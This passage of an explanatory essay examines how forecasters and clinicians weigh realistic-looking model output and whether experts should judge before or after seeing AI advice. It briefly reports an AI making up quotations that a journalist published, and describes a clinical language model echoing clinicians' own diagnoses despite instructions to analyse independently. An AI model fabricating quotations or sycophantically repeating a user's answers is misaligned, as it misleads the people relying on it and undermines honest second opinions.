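Detail also doesn't seem to have swayed the panels, which is evidence against the claim that realism always persuades experts. But they could compare the forecast with the observed radar when they scored it, whereas a forecaster on duty has to judge it before the storms arrive.

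Later comparisons gave mixed results. Loken, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Next-Day Probabilistic Severe Weather Forecasts from Coarse- and Fine-Resolution CAMs*, found no significant difference between forecasts on 4 km and 1 km grids over 63 days. An ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions and physics) did somewhat better than the single 4 km forecast, which suggests that computing power is better used to run more forecasts than finer ones. The paper also reviews work in which 1 km grids did help, including British rainfall forecasts up to seven hours ahead. In that time, the forecast of the larger weather pattern has less chance to go wrong, so fine detail is more likely to be in the right place.

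*Postprocessing and Visualization Techniques for Convection-Allowing Ensembles* (Roberts, Jirak and colleagues, 2019) describes how forecasters can use detailed output without taking its locations literally. For each grid point, the software counts how many ensemble members produce an intense storm anywhere within about 40 km, rather than only at the point itself. The resulting map is smoother and looks much less like weather, but its level of detail is closer to what the models can predict.

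### Sharp and smooth forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Convection-allowing models are now routine, and their forecasts still look more realistic than they are accurate. In 2026 the US National Weather Service introduced a new 3 km model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System. Pyle (2026) reports in *RRFS/REFS Webinar* that it captured the structure of supercells (large rotating thunderstorms) well in the 2025 evaluation, but at times started storms too early or made them too intense, and predicted too much rain in heavy downpours.

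Many machine-learning models, by contrast, produce blurred maps because they are trained to minimise the average squared error. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid box and none in the box beside it. A forecast that puts all 10 mm in the wrong box has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Forecasting no rain gives 100, and spreading 5 mm over each box gives 50. The forecast with a realistic downpour scores worst because it is penalised twice, once for missing the rain in one box and again for predicting it in the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a 50 km displacement is penalised over a thousand times more heavily for a storm system than for a planet-sized wave of the same strength, so training removes small features first.

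The blur makes forecasts of heavy rain worse. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a model that learned from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the Weather Service's established 3 km physics model. Its rain forecasts were less skilful than the HRRR's at every threshold except the lightest, 1 to 2 mm in six hours.

Newer generative models avoid most of the blur by starting from random noise and turning it into a plausible weather map. Abdi, Jankov and colleagues (2025), in *HRRRCast*, built one for the United States and judged that its output looked realistic at every range they displayed, up to 18 hours ahead. They scored it by comparing the fraction of each small area that storms covered in the forecast and in reality. It beat the HRRR at all ranges up to 48 hours for light rain (20 dBZ), and up to seven hours for somewhat heavier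 rain (30 dBZ). For still heavier rain (40 dBZ), no model they tested scored high enough to count as usable by their standard.

A blurred version of the same system had lower average errors on most variables than a ten-member ensemble of the sharp one, but was worse at placing intense storms. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a global generative model, reports that the model's sharp single forecasts score worse at long range than blurrier ones. A smooth map can therefore be better for predicting tomorrow's temperature but a poor guide to the heaviest rain. A sharp map shows how intense a storm might be, but its location for the storm is not reliable.

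Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment comparing how smooth and sharp versions of the same forecast affect forecasters' judgement. Forecasters may mistake smoothness for calm weather or sharp detail for precise knowledge. If they analyse the observations before opening any model, they have their own analysis to compare with the model's forecast.

The history of the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), which a new 3 km model replaced in 2026, suggests that knowing a model's record matters more than how its output looks. According to WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (2026), the NAM often made hurricanes far too strong, and its most extreme runs regularly caused an uproar on social media. Meteorologists could easily recognise it as an outlier because they had dozens of other models to compare it with. One said she had used it every day of her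 career although it exaggerated rain and cloud. Unlike the alarmed public, she knew which parts of its maps to discount.

### Why people confuse realism with accuracy

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who studied displays for the US Navy, called misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism". In a 2005 article they traced it to a mistaken belief about seeing. Vision picks up only part of a scene at a time, but people feel that they take in all of it without effort, so they expect a display that resembles the scene to work just as well. Extra detail, however, competes with whatever the viewer needs to find. Naval users liked lifelike three-dimensional ship icons but identified plainer symbols more easily.

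Mary Hegarty, Smallman and their colleagues tested the idea with weather maps in experiments published in 2009 and 2012. Participants read or compared quantities such as pressure and temperature on maps that showed different amounts of information. Information the task did not require, such as terrain, slowed people down and sometimes caused more errors. Participants still often chose the more detailed and realistic maps when given a choice, even if they had experience in meteorology.

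These experiments show that users preferring a display is poor evidence that it helps them, which matters when a hospital or weather office chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer. The experiments measured preference and reading performance, so they do not show that anyone believed a wrong forecast because it looked real.

People who build simulations may also trust them too much. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, draws on interviews and years of observation among climate modellers and other atmospheric scientists, mainly in the United States. Lahsen concluded that modellers were sometimes less able to see a model's faults than some of its users, such as atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations. Modellers have careers and years of work invested in their models, they also use components that others built, and some described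 how easily they slipped into treating the simulated world as the real one. She argued that they therefore do not fit well into the "certainty trough" proposed by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In that pattern, the people who produce a technology know its weaknesses, committed users a little further away are the most certain of it, and people who distrust the institution behind it are the least certain.

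One reply to Lahsen is that some of the modellers she interviewed could describe the temptation, so they were at least partly aware of it. Steve Easterbrook and Timothy Johns gave a more favourable picture in a 2009 study of the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre. The modellers there treated each change to the code as an experiment and checked the results against observations and earlier runs. That study was not designed to refute Lahsen, and modellers can test carefully and still be too confident in the results. Neither study compared how sure modellers were with how often they were right, so neither can establish who is most overconfident. Lahsen's work is weaker evidence for any ranking of who trusts a model most than for the claim that working closely with a model does not guarantee good judgement about it.

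Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes a related mistake, which is to treat results from "model-land", the imaginary world where the model's assumptions are true, as if they held in the real world. If 11 of 14 forecasts in an ensemble produce a severe storm, the chance of a storm in model-land is 79%, but that figure applies to the real world only if storms have followed on about 79% of the past occasions when the ensemble gave it. The 14 forecasts may share the same fault, as the two versions did in 2005. Pyle reports that the members of the Weather Service's new ensemble tend to differ too little from one another for many quantities, more so than in the system it replaced. This makes the forecast look more certain than it should.

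Thompson and Smith describe two ways to avoid trusting a model too much. When the same kind of forecast is made repeatedly, as with daily weather, people can compare predictions with outcomes that were not used to build the model. When it is not, as with the climate late this century, they have to rely on expert judgement about what the model leaves out. Expert judgement is the weaker check, especially if Lahsen is right about how experts come to trust their models, but relying on it at least makes the experts state how far they think the model applies.

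### Answers where people would have said "I don't know"

A language model can give a definite answer without a good basis for one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how such answers affect people's willingness to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to a language model's answers. The researchers chose the questions to make the model fail, and it almost always did.

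In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with a fixed set of wrong AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured how many answers were correct, and some participants in them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

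| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

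Without payment, pooled accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI, while average confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People made bad guesses on questions they would otherwise have skipped, but they also gave fewer correct answers in total, so the AI must have displaced some answers they would have got right.

Paying people made them consult and follow the AI less, but they still lost money by using it. In the experiment without confidence ratings, the averages imply that people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

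Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. When the researchers tried the questions on several leading models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such a model could reasonably have expected help. The effect of payment is better evidence of carelessness. The AI gave the same answers whether or not money was at stake, yet paid participants got more questions right, so some of the others could have done better by relying on their own judgement.

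These experiments don't measure how experts behave, because the participants were not professionals and had no specialist knowledge of the film trivia to set against the AI's advice. It is also unknown how much less often people would answer "I don't know" if the advice were usually right, in which case some decrease would be appropriate. The comparable danger for experts is that they would no longer feel able to say that a scan is unreadable or that the evidence does not settle the question. The experiments make that danger plausible but don't show how large it is.

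### Length and confident wording

The film experiments did not vary how the AI's answers were written, so they cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of having an answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied the writing in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Participants read language models' answers to test questions and estimated how likely each was to be correct. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy.

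A long answer can mislead because each added detail looks like support but is also another claim that could be wrong. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Hedged wording can reduce over-reliance, depending on the phrasing. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 participants answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model hedges every answer, readers either learn to ignore the hedges or start rejecting good advice.

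A confident tone can also fail to persuade. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdict on whether a statement was true or a lie, given at five levels of stated confidence. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying. Accusing a person of lying has social consequences that answering a trivia question does not, so the same confident tone may persuade people in one setting and meet resistance in another.

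Knowing about AI does not reliably protect people from being misled by polished text. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a journalist who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up, and that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotes. Fabricated quotations are especially hard to catch by reading because a well-made one looks exactly like a real one, so the only way to check a quotation is to find the original.

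### Asking for the record

An expert can judge an output by the model's verified record for the same quantity, scale and lead time, rather than by whether it looks right. The record of the generative weather model that Abdi and colleagues built supports using it to forecast where light rain will fall tomorrow, but not which town an intense storm will hit, however convincing the storm looks.

Sometimes a record that specific does not exist. When someone asked how the new 3 km model handled storms that form without a strong large-scale trigger, the National Weather Service answered that its verification data were not divided that finely. Instead, it asked specialists to look at three recent windstorms of that kind, and they found the new model about as good as the HRRR. Three cases are weak evidence, because a model that failed badly on one such storm in four would still have a 42% chance of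 avoiding a bad failure on three in a row.

A doctor who asks a language model whether two drugs are safe together for a patient with failing kidneys should judge the answer by how often the model has answered similar questions correctly, as checked against a reliable source. A high score on a medical exam does not measure this. If nobody has measured it, the doctor should look up the interaction in that source before prescribing.

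## Deciding whether the expert or the model goes first

Experts who see a model's output before judging a case tend to follow it more often than experts who judge the case first. That helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the better order depends on how accurate the model is and how well the expert can tell good advice from bad.

### How the model's accuracy affects the choice

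For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, a formula describes the trade-off:

accuracy = m[r + (1 − r)u] + (1 − m)q(1 − s)

The model is right in a share m of cases. In those cases, an unaided expert would be right with probability r, and one who would have been wrong makes a useful switch to the model's answer with probability u. When the model is wrong, an unaided expert would be right with probability q, and one who would have been right makes a harmful switch with probability s. Experts in a model-first workflow record no view beforehand, so for them a switch means answering differently than they would have alone.

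Suppose r is 0.8 and q is 0.7. Suppose also that model-first experts make useful switches 80% of the time and harmful switches 40% of the time, while human-first experts make them 50% and 10% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Model's accuracy | Expert unaided | Human-first | Model-first | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 60% |
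| 78% | 77.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 78% |
| 90% | 79.0% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 90% |
| 95% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 95% |

When the model is right, model-first experts answer correctly 96% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) and human-first experts 90%. When it is wrong, the figures are 42% (0.7 × 0.6) and 63%. Putting the model first therefore raises accuracy by 6 points when the model is right and lowers it by 21 points when it is wrong. The two orders are equally accurate when the model is right 3.5 times as often as it is wrong, or about 78% of the time. The loss is larger than the gain because these experts are usually right on their own, so a wrong model can spoil more answers than a right model can correct.

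If a model is right only 60% of the time, experts who see its answer first do worse than they would with no model. Above about 91% accuracy, the model does better alone than with an expert in either order, because experts reject its right answers more often than they correct its wrong ones. Each extra point of model accuracy adds 0.27 points to the final accuracy when the expert goes first and 0.54 when the model does, so having the expert go first is less risky when nobody knows how accurate the model is on the cases at hand.

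The formula counts every error as equally bad. It also assumes that experts never abandon a right answer when the model agrees with it, although clinicians in the ear study did so 33 times. A more serious problem is that a first reading might help experts recognise which advice to take, as well as making them stubborn. If it did, they would make more useful switches and fewer harmful ones, and having the expert go first would be better at any level of model accuracy. Only trials can show whether a first reading has this effect.

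### Early versions of the human-first order

Radiologists used a human-first order long before language models existed. Computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and when it served as a "second reader", the radiologist read the images before turning the marks on. The software's disappointing results are usually blamed on its technical limits. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues suggest that psychology may also have contributed, with radiologists relying too much on the marks or second-guessing correct first readings. If so, reading first did not fully protect them from the software's influence.

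Later researchers tested "cognitive forcing", designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The software might, for example, show its answer only on request or make the user wait while it loads. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this work and reports that such designs improved performance and reduced reliance on AI but slowed decisions. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice relied less on that advice when it was wrong.

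Other results were weaker. Green and Chen found that asking people for a prediction first improved overall performance only marginally, and Fogliato's group detected no effect in an earlier experiment. All these experiments tested laypeople. Experts have established routines for reading a scan or examining a patient, and may respond differently when software interrupts them.

### Veterinary radiologists who read first

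Fogliato and colleagues therefore ran their own trial with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each image. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red triangle beside any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these estimates together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before revealing the AI's output, and could then revise them.

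The model-first radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the human-first group. The gap was larger for findings the AI had flagged. The model-first group marked 71% of these as present, and the human-first group marked 65%. To check whether the extra agreement was justified, the researchers looked at findings on which radiologists normally agree, because the correct answer is most certain for those.

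| Accuracy on the findings with the most certain answers | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Model-first readers were about 2 percentage points more accurate than human-first readers when the AI was right and about 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the model-first order gives higher accuracy if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. This threshold is rough because the percentages behind it have standard errors of 1 to 4 points. The AI was right on 94% of findings, which implies a small model-first advantage. That fits the overall accuracy of 91% for the model-first group and 90% for the human-first group.

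Those overall scores are a poor measure of the quality of the readings, because only about 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, better than either group. The error rates are more informative, and they hardly differed between the groups. The model-first group missed 16% of the real findings and raised false alarms on 8% of the absent ones, while the human-first group missed 17% and raised false alarms on 9%.

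The 60% threshold provided a cleaner test of the AI's influence, because findings just above and below it are almost equally likely to be real, but only those above it carry a red triangle. Model-first readers marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present, and 48% of those just above it. For human-first readers, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Human-first readers seldom changed an answer after seeing a flag, so most of their increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra increase among model-first readers is good evidence that the triangle itself influenced them.

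Human-first readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They changed about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, far below the 50% useful-switch rate in the illustration above. In effect, the trial compared radiologists who used the AI with radiologists who had mostly finished before they saw it, and it shows that an expert can go first and then gain almost nothing from the model.

The human-first readers rated the AI as less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. This is a drawback, because disagreement between two competent readers is a good reason to ask a third.

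Going first did not noticeably slow the experts down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the trial could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The evidence on agreement is also fairly weak, because the trial had only 19 participants and used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The effect on agreement was concentrated in findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings that the AI had flagged, the groups marked 67% and 65% as present, so experts may resist an early suggestion better when they know the stakes are high. The researchers chose that comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs testing in another trial.

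### When going first improves judgement

Another experiment found that going first improved experts' judgement of advice rather than just making them follow it less. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, others received it with the clinical information, and a control group received none. Physicians who diagnosed first were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning their confidence most closely matched how often they were right. The control group did worst on both measures.

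According to *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, the physicians who diagnosed first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. In the formula, this means more useful switches and fewer harmful ones, which would make it better for the expert to go first with any model.

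Fogliato's veterinary radiologists were no more selective about advice when they went first, and the design of the tasks may explain why. Each had 1,320 judgements to make, and the AI gave only a likelihood and a flag, whereas Yin's physicians could examine the AI's reasoning on each case. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged Yin's physicians to deal with contradictions they would otherwise have passed over. A hospital that has its doctors enter a quick first answer and then click past the AI's output should expect a result closer to Fogliato's.

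The difficulty of the case also seems to matter. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in both orders. Having the doctor go first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance on difficult ones. On simpler cases, seeing the AI's answer early risked automation bias.

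The paper attributes the poor results on difficult cases to professional identity. A senior specialist whose standing depends on independent judgement may resist an AI that openly contradicts a diagnosis they have already given. This is plausible, but the formula provides a simpler explanation, and both could be true. Experts are wrong more often on hard cases, so sticking to a first view leads to more errors.

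If r falls to 0.4 and q to 0.3 while the switching rates stay the same, model-first experts do better whenever the model is right more than a third of the time. With a model that is right on 60% of these cases, they reach 60.0% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for human-first experts. On the easier cases in the first example, experts did better going first when the model was right 60% of the time. The reversal depends on the model handling hard cases better than the expert does, and it disappears if the same cases are equally hard for both.

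### A language model that saw the clinicians' answers

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model, with the expert going first or the model going first. Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from.

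The 27 model-first clinicians gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its analysis before writing their own. The 43 human-first clinicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system analysed the case and compared its view with the clinician's, commenting on each diagnosis. The clinicians then kept or revised their answers.

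| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| Model-first | 85% |

Both orders beat working without AI. The model-first group scored about 3 points higher than the human-first group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with anything from a small human-first advantage to a sizeable model-first one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points.

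The 75% baseline came from the human-first group's own first answers, so there was no separate group without AI. Part of that group's improvement may therefore have come from taking a second look at the case. The researchers didn't measure how well the model-first clinicians performed unaided. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five people, which makes chance differences between the two groups more likely.

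The orders differed more on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, which are the final diagnosis and the next steps. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a mark out of four. This is the trial's best evidence for putting the model first, but it was a secondary comparison, and the test treated each clinician's cases as if different people had completed them. An analysis that allowed for this would probably give a wider interval, which could include zero.

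A deeper problem with the comparison is that the two groups did not receive the same advice. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but it often repeated them anyway. To measure this, the researchers compared clinicians' first answers from 29 human-first encounters with the AI's supposedly independent analyses in both groups. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the clinician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

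The AI's list had room for five diagnoses. If three repeated the clinician's own, only two could be ones the clinician had missed, and the repetition could look like confirmation from a second doctor. The trial therefore probably understates how well clinicians can do when they go first and the model sees only the case. The size of the understatement is unknown because the sample covered only two of the six cases and the researchers did not measure how the repetition affected scores. A fair comparison of the two orders would withhold the expert's answer from the model until the model had produced its own, which would also prevent sycophancy from shaping the model's answer.

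Even with this handicap, human-first clinicians used the AI far more than the veterinary radiologists did. Their score on actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They had to confirm or change each answer after reading comments on it, which makes the AI hard to ignore. They may also have worked longer. Human-first cases averaged 688 seconds and model-first cases 631, but chance could explain the gap. After the researchers excluded six human-first participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was less likely to be due to chance.

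Everett and colleagues report the AI's score without a clinician as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. They give a median of 89.5% in the discussion, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the mean. Both figures are above the average for either group of clinicians, though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is based on only 30 AI answers, and graders counted the first three of the AI's seven suggested next steps as its choices, although it had not been asked to rank them. The clinicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and a more accurate model would further strengthen the case for using it first or alone.

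### Planted errors in both orders

Pesapane and colleagues tested how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in each order. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale that grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists did not know about these errors, which were plausible enough that a reader would not dismiss them at once.

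When the AI's advice appeared first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases with planted errors (36.1%). When they read first, they changed a correct reading to match wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The gap is 2.2 percentage points. If all the readings were independent, its standard error would be:

√(0.361 × 0.639 ÷ 180 + 0.339 × 0.661 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.050

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of the model going first to 12 points in favour of the expert going first. Even this interval is too narrow, because each of the six radiologists contributed many readings, and one person's readings tend to be similar. The experiment therefore cannot show either that the order makes no difference or that it makes a useful one.

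The two percentages also measure different things. The human-first figure includes only cases where the radiologist began with a correct reading and abandoned it. Some of the 180 first readings were presumably already wrong, so they could not count as harmful switches. If 86% were correct, which was roughly the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the other mammograms, the harmful-switch rate among correct first readings would be about 39%. The model-first figure may include radiologists who would have chosen the same wrong category without any advice. Correcting both problems would raise the human-first rate and lower the model-first rate, and might reverse their order.

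The researchers call the human-first errors "anchoring-related revision bias", which is a confusing label. Anchoring would keep radiologists too close to their first reading, but a radiologist who drops a correct reading for the AI's wrong one has moved too far from it. "Harmful switch" describes the error better, and if the mammogram still showed evidence against the AI's advice, the error is also strong automation bias. A radiologist anchored on their own view would keep a wrong first reading after the AI gave the right answer. The counts exclude that error, although it is the main risk of having the radiologist go first.

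*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their first reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. A human-first workflow should produce revisions that follow a second look at the image. Feeling more certain because the AI agrees, without looking again, is closer to automation bias.

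### Whether heatmaps and explanations help

Adding heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image contributed most to the AI's output, made the largest difference in the mammography experiment. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the planted errors in 32 of 180 model-first cases (17.8%) and 31 of 180 human-first cases (17.2%), about half as often as without them. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error fell by 44% in the model-first order and 39% in the human-first order, less than the 62% and 59% implied by the raw counts.

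Heatmaps may not work as well in a clinic. The heatmap session came last, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. The planted errors may also have made heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers changed the AI's recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still reflected its original analysis, so a radiologist might notice that a high-suspicion recommendation came with a heatmap showing nothing suspicious. When a model makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look more convincing.

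Written explanations can have that effect, at least on people without expertise. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Experts who can compare an explanation with their own knowledge can make better use of it, but Pesapane's most experienced radiologists still followed about one planted error in six when heatmaps were on the screen. Because 30% of the recommendations in Pesapane's study were wrong, its rates can't be assumed to apply in an ordinary clinic.

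### Advice during a consultation

Some systems give advice while the expert is still collecting evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all based on difficult cases. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and continually updated lists of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses.

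After statistical adjustment, the doctors' list of diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, as they could in a real surgery, so the gain over normal practice may be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

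Unlike Pesapane's study, the experiment measured how often doctors would have made the AI's mistake anyway, because the assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, although it too could be due to chance.

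Advice given during a consultation can change what evidence the doctor gathers. A doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism" on the screen may ask about leg pain and never ask the question that would have pointed to a different diagnosis. The conversation also influenced the advice, because the assistant could analyse only what the doctor and patient had said. Neither the doctor nor the assistant therefore gave an independent opinion. No group received the advice at the end of the consultation, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting would have been better.

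Early input may be more valuable when the model has information that people lack. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), online teams working on a product development task made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of the discussion than in the second. Facts such as a patient's allergies or earlier test results belong at the start of a case, and a system can supply them then while withholding its diagnosis.

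### Choosing an order

Having the expert go first is a reasonable default when the model's accuracy on the cases at hand is unknown. In the illustration, the results of this order depended less on the quality of the model. It also leaves a record of experts' initial answers, which a hospital or weather office can later use to estimate how often switching helped or harmed. The trials give this default only moderate support. Yin's result favours it, and the veterinary trial found a trade-off with little overall effect. Everett's trial somewhat favoured showing the model's answer first, but the advice given to its human-first group echoed their own answers. Going first is least justified when experts barely look at the model's output afterwards, and the veterinary radiologists' 70 revisions suggest that this may happen.

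A model's measured record can justify putting it first, especially on cases that experts often get wrong. The record can also raise the question of whether the expert's review improves the result, as the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations does. In the veterinary trial, the AI alone raised fewer false alarms than either group of radiologists but missed slightly more findings (18%, compared with 16% and 17%). Of the findings that needed immediate care, it missed 9%, while the radiologists missed 14% in the model-first group and 15% in the human-first group. Using a model alone also requires that the law permit it, that someone remain responsible for the result, and that someone will notice if the model's accuracy falls.

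| | Favours human-first | Favours model-first | Favours the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on similar cases | Unknown, or no better than the expert's | Measured and clearly better than the expert's | Measured and better than experts achieve with it in either order |
| Expert's unaided judgement | Usually right, even when the model is wrong | Often wrong on cases the model gets right | Rarely corrects the model's mistakes |
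| Type of case | Clear or moderately difficult | Hard for the expert but not for the model | Routine, and similar to the cases used to test the model |
| What the model adds | A judgement on evidence the expert can also examine | Information the expert does not have | A judgement that later results will confirm or correct |
| Costlier mistake | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Delay, or a wrong override by the expert |
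| Time available | Enough for a full first reading | Enough to check the output but not for a full first reading | Too little for a useful check |

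## Forming and recording a view from direct observation

Forming a view before consulting a model protects an expert only if they have actually examined the evidence. The procedure starts with examining the raw evidence and describing it before interpreting it. The expert then lists at least two hypotheses, gives each a probability or range, and writes down what observation would change their mind. They timestamp and lock this record before consulting the model.

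In this invented example, a forecaster in Oklahoma has to judge one morning in late May whether storms will form that afternoon.

| Time | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 07:50 | Question: will there be a thunderstorm within 40 km of the airport between 14:00 and 20:00? |
| 08:05 | Dew point 19 °C at the airport, 8 °C at stations 150 km west. Wind southerly in the moist air, south-westerly in the dry air. Low cloud overhead, clear sky to the west. Weather balloon: 20 °C at 1.15 km above the ground, warmer than the air just below. |
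| 08:20 | Storms occurred on 12 of 40 past late-May days with similar morning moisture (30%). |
| 08:30 | A: storms form where moist and dry air meet, and reach the area (30%). B: storms form locally, along the edge of the cloud (10%). C: the warm layer holds and no storms form (60%). |
| 08:35 | If it is 28 °C or cooler and still overcast at 13:00, storms go below 20%. If it reaches 31 °C before 14:00 and the dry air is within 80 km, storms go above 60%. |
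| 08:40 | Record locked. No model output seen today. |
| 08:41 | Model opened. |

The dew point, a measure of moisture, is the temperature to which air must cool before water condenses. The balloon reading matters because a warm layer, which forecasters call a cap, stops air from rising into storm clouds. Rising air cools by about 9.8 °C per kilometre until cloud forms. Air must start at about 20 + (9.8 × 1.15) ≈ 31 °C to be as warm as the layer when it gets there, which explains the second threshold in the 08:35 entry.

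### Examining and describing the evidence

Looking at the raw evidence first guards against following a model's output without checking it, but forecasters can see model output without realising it. Many weather maps that look like plain observations are computer analyses, which start from a short model forecast and correct it with station reports. The first look should therefore be at the station values themselves. The previous shift's forecast can also expose the morning forecaster to a model's prediction.

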